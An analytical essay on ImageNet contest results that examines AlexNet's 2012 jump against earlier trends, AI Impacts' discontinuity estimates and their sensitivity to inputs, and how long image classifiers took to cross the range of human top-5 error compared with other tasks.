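Publication dates can lag behind progress, since companies choose when to publish and a network may have existed for months before its paper. Contest dates have the same problem. AlexNet's 9.4-point reduction appeared on one day in October 2012 because the organisers released the scores that day. The error must have fallen in stages inside the Toronto laboratory as the team added its design changes. Monthly contests would probably have shown a few steep drops instead of one, but the decline over the year would still have been very steep.

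### The winners' leads

Breakthroughs may also show up in the gap between first and second place. One team should finish far ahead if the year's progress came from its own discovery, while several teams should score about the same if the progress came from ideas that everyone had.

The last column below shows what share of the fall in the winning error since the previous contest would have remained if the winner had not entered. The 2011 runner-up was Amsterdam, for which Russakovsky and colleagues list an error of 31.0 percent. The winners' leads in the other years come from ImageNet's results pages.

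| Contest | Winner's lead (points) | Lead as a share of the runner-up's error (%) | Share of the fall without the winner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.46 | 16 | |
| 2011 | 5.2 | 17 | none |
| 2012 | 9.75 | 37 | none |
| 2013 | 1.21 | 9 | 74 |
| 2014 | 0.67 | 9 | 87 |
| 2015 | 0.01 | 0.4 | more than 99 |
| 2016 | 0.04 | 1 | 93 |
| 2017 | 0.23 | 9 | 69 |

Without AlexNet, the lowest error in 2012 would have been 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the year before. From 2013 on, the runner-up's result alone would have produced at least two-thirds of each year's fall in error. The winner made the least difference in 2015, when ReCeption came so close to ResNet that the curve would look the same without ResNet.

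A large lead does not prove a breakthrough, however. The NEC team won by 5.5 points in 2010, but its method did not become dominant. The lead was large because the field was small and uneven. ImageNet lists the five best teams of that year at 28.2, 33.6, 44.6, 46.6 and 54.4 percent error, a spread of 26 points. It lists the five best teams of 2016 within 0.27 points of one another. More and better-equipped teams will produce closer finishes even if they share no ideas.

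This objection is weaker for 2012. According to ImageNet, the teams that placed second (Tokyo) through fifth (Amsterdam) were within 3.4 points of one another, and AlexNet led the best of them by almost three times that spread.

A narrow lead can understate the winner's influence, because removing the winner from a year's results does not remove what its rivals had learned from that team in earlier years. Clarifai's lead in 2013 was small because most of its rivals had copied AlexNet's approach, and Microsoft's 2015 networks used Google's batch normalisation. The close finishes are good evidence that ideas spread within about a year, but weaker evidence that the ideas would have appeared as quickly without the teams that published them.

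The 2017 result is a partial exception to the pattern of shared progress. WMW's lead was tiny in percentage points, but it was 9 percent of the runner-up's error, as large a relative lead as Clarifai's or GoogLeNet's.

### AI Impacts' test of AlexNet

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, formally tested the 2012 jump in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020), part of a larger investigation of discontinuities, meaning jumps well ahead of an earlier trend. The group calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate a jump equals, and checks whether the result is more than ten.

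AI Impacts took the scores for 2010 to 2012 from Russakovsky and colleagues' paper and assumed that the trend before AlexNet was a straight line. It drew the line on three scales: the error itself, the logarithm of the error, and 1 divided by the error. It considered the last two more plausible because it expected cutting the error from 50 to 49 percent to be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent.

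AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend on the first scale, 4 on the second and 6 on the third. AI Impacts therefore concluded that it was not a discontinuity of more than 10 years, but listed the 6-year figure among notable smaller discontinuities.

The figures are easy to reproduce. If each contest counts as one year, then

years ahead = (step from 2011 to 2012) / (step from 2010 to 2011) − 1

For the plain error, the drop was 9.4/2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years ahead of the trend, where the 1 subtracts the year of progress that the trend would have brought anyway. The same calculation gives 0.453/0.089 − 1 = 4.1 years with the logarithm of the error and 2.22/0.33 − 1 = 5.7 years with the reciprocal. Log-odds, which AI Impacts did not use, would give 3.7 years.

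The contests were not exactly a year apart, however. The step before AlexNet's took almost 14 months, and AlexNet's took less than 12. With the actual dates, AI Impacts' three figures rise to 3.5, 4.9 and 6.7 years, all still below ten.

On the first scale, no system could have gotten ten years ahead of the trend. At 2.4 points per year, that requires a fall of 11 × 2.4 = 26.4 points, and the 2011 winner's error was only 25.8 percent, so even a system that made no errors would have failed the test. The other two scales leave little room. To pass, AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.7 percent on the logarithmic scale or 13.3 percent on the reciprocal one. Clarifai did not get below 11.7 percent until a year later.

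### How much two data points can support

The larger weakness is that the earlier trend has only two points. AI Impacts acknowledges that this trend is very short and that its shape is "entirely ambiguous". A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the data can't show how far a normal year strays from the trend. The formula also divides by the step between those points, so a small change in either one has a large effect on the answer.

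The next table repeats the calculation with the 2011 score moved by one point in either direction.

| Winning error in 2011 (%) | Years ahead, plain error | Years ahead, logarithm | Years ahead, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8 (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

Sampling error is too small to shift the score that far, at about 0.14 points. A change in the test is not, and no one knows to within a point how the new categories of 2011 affected the error. If they made the test 0.8 points easier, AlexNet would pass the ten-year mark on the reciprocal scale. (On the 2010 test alone, where the two steps were 2.5 and 8.7 points, it would be 2.5 years ahead on the plain scale.)

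The result also depends on whose progress counts as the trend. XRCE's own error fell by 7.8 points between 2010 and 2011. Measured against that, AlexNet was 0.2 years ahead on the plain scale and 1.4 years ahead on the reciprocal one. The best score from any team is a better yardstick for a claim about the state of the art, so XRCE's trend is not a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 11.8 years with modest changes to the inputs, so this method cannot settle whether the jump was larger or smaller than ten years of progress.

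Older contests might supply a longer trend. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions PASCAL VOC, a similar contest that had run since 2005 but had far fewer classes, only 20 in its 2012 edition. Joining its scores to ImageNet's would require assuming how scores convert between two quite different tests, and whether the descent looked smooth would depend on that assumption.

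### A jump or a change of pace

Another approach is to include the later contests and test whether AlexNet's jump stands out from the series as a whole. Because nobody had those later results in 2012, this doesn't test whether AlexNet was surprising at the time.

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of all eight winning errors against their dates gives a halving time of 20.5 months and accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Every score lies within about 21 percent of the line. AlexNet's error of 16.4 percent is 9 percent above the 15.0 percent that the line gives for October 2012. A straight line fitted to the errors themselves accounts for only 93 percent of their variation and gives an error below zero for July 2017.

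Almost any series that keeps falling will lie close to some such line, so the good fit does not mean that progress was smooth. The deviations of up to 21 percent are many times larger than the sampling error, so they reflect real changes in pace. The fit does rule out the possibility that AlexNet put the field permanently ahead of its long-run course. AlexNet looks more like the point where the field's slow progress became fast.

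The halving times also suggest that AlexNet was not an isolated jump, because the old pace did not return afterward. Before AlexNet, the winning error was on course to halve in about nine years. The halving time was 17.8 months for AlexNet's own step and 17.2 months over the next three contests. The pre-AlexNet estimate is again the weak part of this comparison, because it rests on a single step between two different tests. Measured by XRCE's own improvement, the earlier pace would be about three times as fast, but the error would still have taken twice as long to halve as it did in the three years after AlexNet.

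## How many years the crossing of the human range took

According to AI Impacts, image classifiers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. That estimate depends on the scores of very few people. It ranges from six months to nearly five years if other published human scores are used, or if results are dated by paper instead of by contest.

### The people who took the test

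Russakovsky and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, with human annotators. The annotators saw each test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category, and chose up to five categories. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author, practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images. A second annotator practised on 100 and labelled 258.

The researchers had trouble finding other people to label the images. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) recalls that even friends in the Stanford laboratory who worked on the contest found the task extremely hard. Their error rates still reached 13 to 15 percent after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list of categories to about 100.

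AI Impacts needed a score for beginners, so its researchers and a few friends took the test using the public version of Karpathy's interface. They had no time limit and spent as long on their guesses as they were willing to.

| People | Practice images | Images labelled | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' five testers | none reported | not reported | 11 to 26, median 19 |
| Karpathy's labmates | almost none | not reported | up to 13 to 15 |
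| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0 |
| Karpathy | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1 |
| Karpathy or the second annotator correct | as above | 204 | 2.4 |

The high error rates had more to do with the list of categories than with eyesight. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. Without those mistakes, the annotator's error rate would have been about 6 percent instead of 12.

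Karpathy made 76 errors on 1,500 photographs. Of these, 28 involved telling similar animals apart, 18 involved categories he had not thought of, and 4 came from having too few example pictures. GoogLeNet made 102 errors on the same photographs. Only 7 involved similar species, but 22 involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of Karpathy's errors.

More practice would therefore have lowered Karpathy's error. If he had known the whole list and had enough examples, he would have made 54 mistakes, or 3.6 percent. If he had also halved his mistakes on similar animals, his error would have been 2.7 percent. In February 2015, Karpathy similarly suggested that a group of dedicated experts might reach 3 percent, with about 2 percent as an optimistic limit. He wrote that "Human accuracy is not a point" because it depends on how much effort and expertise people bring.

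### What the 2.4 percent means

The 2.4 percent error rate combines two annotators' answers, and neither annotator scored it alone. Karpathy and the second annotator both labeled the same 204 test images, and Russakovsky and colleagues counted an image as correct if either of them got it right. Both were right on 174 images, only Karpathy on 19, only the second annotator on 6, and neither on 5, which is 2.4 percent of the 204.

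This makes the pair look better than they were. Between them they could name up to ten categories for one photograph, and it counted as correct if either of them had named the right label. A real team would have had to agree on five guesses without seeing the label. GoogLeNet, with only five guesses per photograph, had an error of 4.9 percent on the same photographs.

However, the organisers thought two of the five failures had wrong labels. With so few failures, the 95 percent interval around the 2.4 percent figure runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 percent. The figure is a rough guess at what careful people could achieve together, and it is useful as the upper end of the human range only because there is no better one on this measure.

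### AI Impacts' three years

AI Impacts used its testers' median error of 19 percent as the beginner level and Karpathy's 5.1 percent as the trained level. In 2012, AlexNet became the first contest entry to beat the beginner level. AI Impacts cites the 15.3 percent error AlexNet achieved with outside training data, but the date is the same using the 16.4 percent it achieved with only the contest's own images.

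AI Impacts marks the end of the crossing with the 4.49 percent error of a single 152-layer ResNet. This is a validation score, whereas Karpathy labelled test images. Using a test score instead would not change the date, because Microsoft's ensemble scored 3.57 percent on the test images and that result came out on the same day, 10 December 2015.

The end date is more questionable, because Microsoft published a test error of 4.94 percent for its PReLU network on 6 February 2015, ten months before ResNet's result. Measured from AlexNet's result on 13 October 2012, the crossing took 3.2 years if it ended with ResNet and 2.3 years if it ended with the PReLU network.

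### Crossing times for other endpoints

The next table gives the number of years since the first contest whose winner beat the lower human standard. The "contest" column ends at the first contest whose winner beat the higher standard, and the "published" column ends at the first published test score to beat it.

The last column removes the effect of the gaps between results. It assumes that the error fell steadily, halving every 20.5 months as on the straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight winning scores:

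crossing time = 20.5 months × log₂(starting error / final error)

For 19 and 5.1 percent, the ratio is 3.73 and its base-2 logarithm is 1.90, which gives 39 months.

| From (%) | To (%) | Contest (months) | Published (months) | Steady pace (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, best of AI Impacts' testers | 5.1, Karpathy | 16 | 6 | 23 |
| 12.0, second annotator | 5.1, Karpathy | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| 19, median of AI Impacts' testers | 5.1, Karpathy | 38 | 28 | 39 |
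| 12.0, second annotator | 2.4, either annotator correct | 44 | 44 | 48 |
| 19, median of AI Impacts' testers | 3, Karpathy's guess for experts | 47 | 47 | 55 |
| 19, median of AI Impacts' testers | 2.4, either annotator correct | 57 | 57 | 61 |

AI Impacts' estimate of three years holds up fairly well for the endpoints it chose. Assuming a steady pace of improvement gives almost the same figure as using the contest dates, so the timing of the contests has little effect. The choice of endpoints matters much more. Moving the final error from 5.1 to 2.4 percent adds at least a year and a half, and starting from the best of the five testers instead of the median subtracts nearly two years.

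The starting scores are also the least certain. The second annotator's 12.0 percent has a standard error of 2 points, and Clarifai's winning score in 2013 was only 0.3 points lower, at 11.7 percent. If the annotator's true error rate was 11 percent, GoogLeNet would have been the first winner to beat it, nine months after Clarifai's win.

AI Impacts' five testers were not a random sample. Even if they had been, their scores would give only a rough estimate for the typical beginner. A confidence interval of about 94 percent for the median would run from 11 to 26 percent, the lowest and highest of the five scores.

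AlexNet was the first winner to beat both the weakest tester, who had a 26 percent error, and the median one on the photographs used in the interface. XRCE won in 2011 with 25.8 percent, which would put the start of the crossing a year earlier, but it scored 27.1 percent on the interface's photographs, which come from the later version of the contest.

### Whether 4.94 percent passed 5.1

Karpathy's score comes from a sample of 1,500 images, so its standard error is

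√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) = 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points. His error on the full test set would probably have been between 4.0 and 6.2 percent. The PReLU network's lead of less than 0.2 points is far too small to show that it was better than he was. On 1,500 images, an error of 4.94 percent is 74 mistakes, against Karpathy's 76.

Karpathy's sample may also have been slightly harder than the full test set. GoogLeNet's error was 6.8 percent on the sample and 6.66 percent overall. If the sample was harder for Karpathy by the same amount, his error on all 100,000 images would have been about 4.9 percent, which would make the comparison a tie.

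The results before and after February 2015 are clearer. GoogLeNet was very probably worse than Karpathy. Russakovsky and colleagues treated the two sets of answers as separate samples and found a probability of 0.022 that chance alone would give him so large a lead. Since both labelled the same images, a sharper test uses only the 118 that just one of them got right. Karpathy was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46. If they were equally good, the probability of so large a lead for him would be about 0.01.

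ResNet's 3.57 percent was 2.6 standard errors below Karpathy's score, so by December 2015 the best system was very probably better than he was. AI Impacts' end date for the crossing therefore matches the date of the first convincing result, although the 4.49 percent it cites would not have been convincing by itself. The 2015 contest was also the first after GoogLeNet's, so if only contest results are counted, the end date is the same for any trained human error between 3.57 and 6.66 percent.

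Kaiming He and colleagues put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the title of the PReLU paper, but they limited the claim to the ImageNet dataset. Their network could name a komondor (a breed of dog) or a coucal (a bird), which most people could not. It still failed on photographs that people find easy, especially when recognizing the object required understanding the context, as with a spotlight above a stage. They noted that machines also made obvious errors on everyday objects in the PASCAL contest.

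### Trained people and corrected labels

Vaishaal Shankar, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of the researchers labelled 2,000 photographs between December 2019 and January 2020. Half of the photographs came from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four members of the team had collected earlier by closely following the original method.

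Each person or network had one guess per photograph instead of the five allowed in the contest. The guess counted as correct if it matched any label the reviewers had accepted, so naming the laptop in a picture labelled "desk" was no longer a mistake.

The five people also prepared far more thoroughly than Karpathy had. They trained on a set of 3,000 images, with special exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a guide to 431 of the categories. During the test they could look at 100 example pictures per category, while Karpathy had 13. They typically took 26 seconds per image, though the hardest images took up to 40 minutes.

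The table gives their accuracies as error rates, so lower is better. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best networks at the time, and FixRes had been trained on a billion extra pictures from Instagram.

| Person or network | Validation images (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Validation images of objects only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 15.8 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| AdvProp | 6.4 | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| FixRes | 4.5 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
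| Person A | 8.1 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Person B | 5.3 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Person C | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Person D | 4.3 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Person E | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The researchers concluded that only the latest models of 2020 matched their best labeller. Even this overstates the models' performance. FixRes beat persons A and B on the validation images, but person E beat FixRes (p = 0.037 in a paired test).

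By this measure, the crossing had barely begun when the PReLU paper came out. The five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, so even the weakest of them was still ahead. FixRes was still inside the human range five years later. If the crossing began with AlexNet, it took more than seven years instead of three. However, that starting date comes from the top-5 comparison, because the researchers did not test untrained people.

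The change from five guesses to one helps explain the difference, because a network could no longer list all five of ImageNet's turtle categories for a picture of a turtle. Among the 72 networks the researchers tested, the typical network's accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower with one guess and corrected labels than with five guesses and the original labels.

The human standard also rose. With one guess per photograph, Person E missed 2.7 percent, about half of Karpathy's error rate with five. Some of that improvement must come from the corrected labels, and some from better training, which dealt with the main causes of Karpathy's mistakes. Because the scoring and the training changed together, the study cannot show how much each lengthened the crossing.

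Persons A, B and C had helped to correct the labels of the same photographs, and remembering some of them might have raised their scores, although they did not look at the images for six months before training. Persons D and E had never seen the test photographs and still beat FixRes, so memory cannot explain the overall result.

The human lead was larger and more consistent on inanimate objects, which make up 590 of the 1,000 categories. All five people beat FixRes on them, with the best person about 4 points ahead on the validation images and nearly 11 on ImageNetV2. People made most of their errors on animals. The ten photographs that all five people got wrong showed nine dogs and a monkey. Of the 27 photographs that all 72 networks got wrong, 19 showed objects.

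The ImageNetV2 results are another reason to doubt that the crossing was over. Each of the five people scored within a point of their accuracy on the validation images, but FixRes lost 5.9 points and fell behind them all. A network could therefore be inside the human range on the validation images and below it on new images collected in almost the same way.

### Longer crossings in other tasks

AI Impacts has made similar estimates for several other tasks, and most of the crossings took decades. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years, from a beginner-level program in 1957 to one rated higher than any human in 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years, ending in 1994. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives an estimate of more than 30 years, ending in 2017.

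Two of the crossings were shorter. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years for the video game, though only up to the level of a strong professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson) gives about ten years for an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs, but this covers only the step from just below expert level to just above it. The ten-year figure is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's own dates, since the first algorithm appeared in 1996 and Google's matched the experts in 2016.

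ImageNet's crossing looks so short partly because the top of its human range is relatively low. It was set by Karpathy, who labelled about 2,000 photographs, counting practice, at roughly one a minute. The chess range, by comparison, extends to the highest rating anyone has ever achieved in a game that many people devote their lives to. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person could do on ImageNet, because classifying its photographs is not a popular activity. A fairer upper end would lengthen the crossing, but even seven or eight years is much less than the board games took.

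Timing also mattered, because the systems entered the human range with AlexNet, just as progress sped up. From 2010 to 2011, the error fell at a rate that would halve it only every 107 months, though this estimate is uncertain. At that rate, going from 19 to 5.1 percent would have taken about 17 years. This suggests that the crossing was short mainly because the error was falling quickly, not because beginners and trained people score about the same.

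### Before and after the human range

AI Impacts estimates that image classification spent more than 14 years below beginner level, counting from LeNet, an early convolutional network from 1998. That figure doesn't measure how fast the error fell on the ILSVRC test, because LeNet read handwritten characters and ImageNet did not yet exist. Within the contest, only 25 months passed between the first results, with an error of 28.2 percent, and AlexNet's.

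In 2020, AI Impacts counted at least five years of continued progress after the crossing. The winning error fell to 2.25 percent in 2017, and a Google network reached 1.2 percent on the validation images in 2021. Trained human performance was therefore not a natural limit on the top-5 score, but the error fell more slowly beyond it. The fourfold reduction from 5.1 to 1.2 percent took about six years, though it was only slightly larger in proportion than the one from 19 to 5.1 percent.
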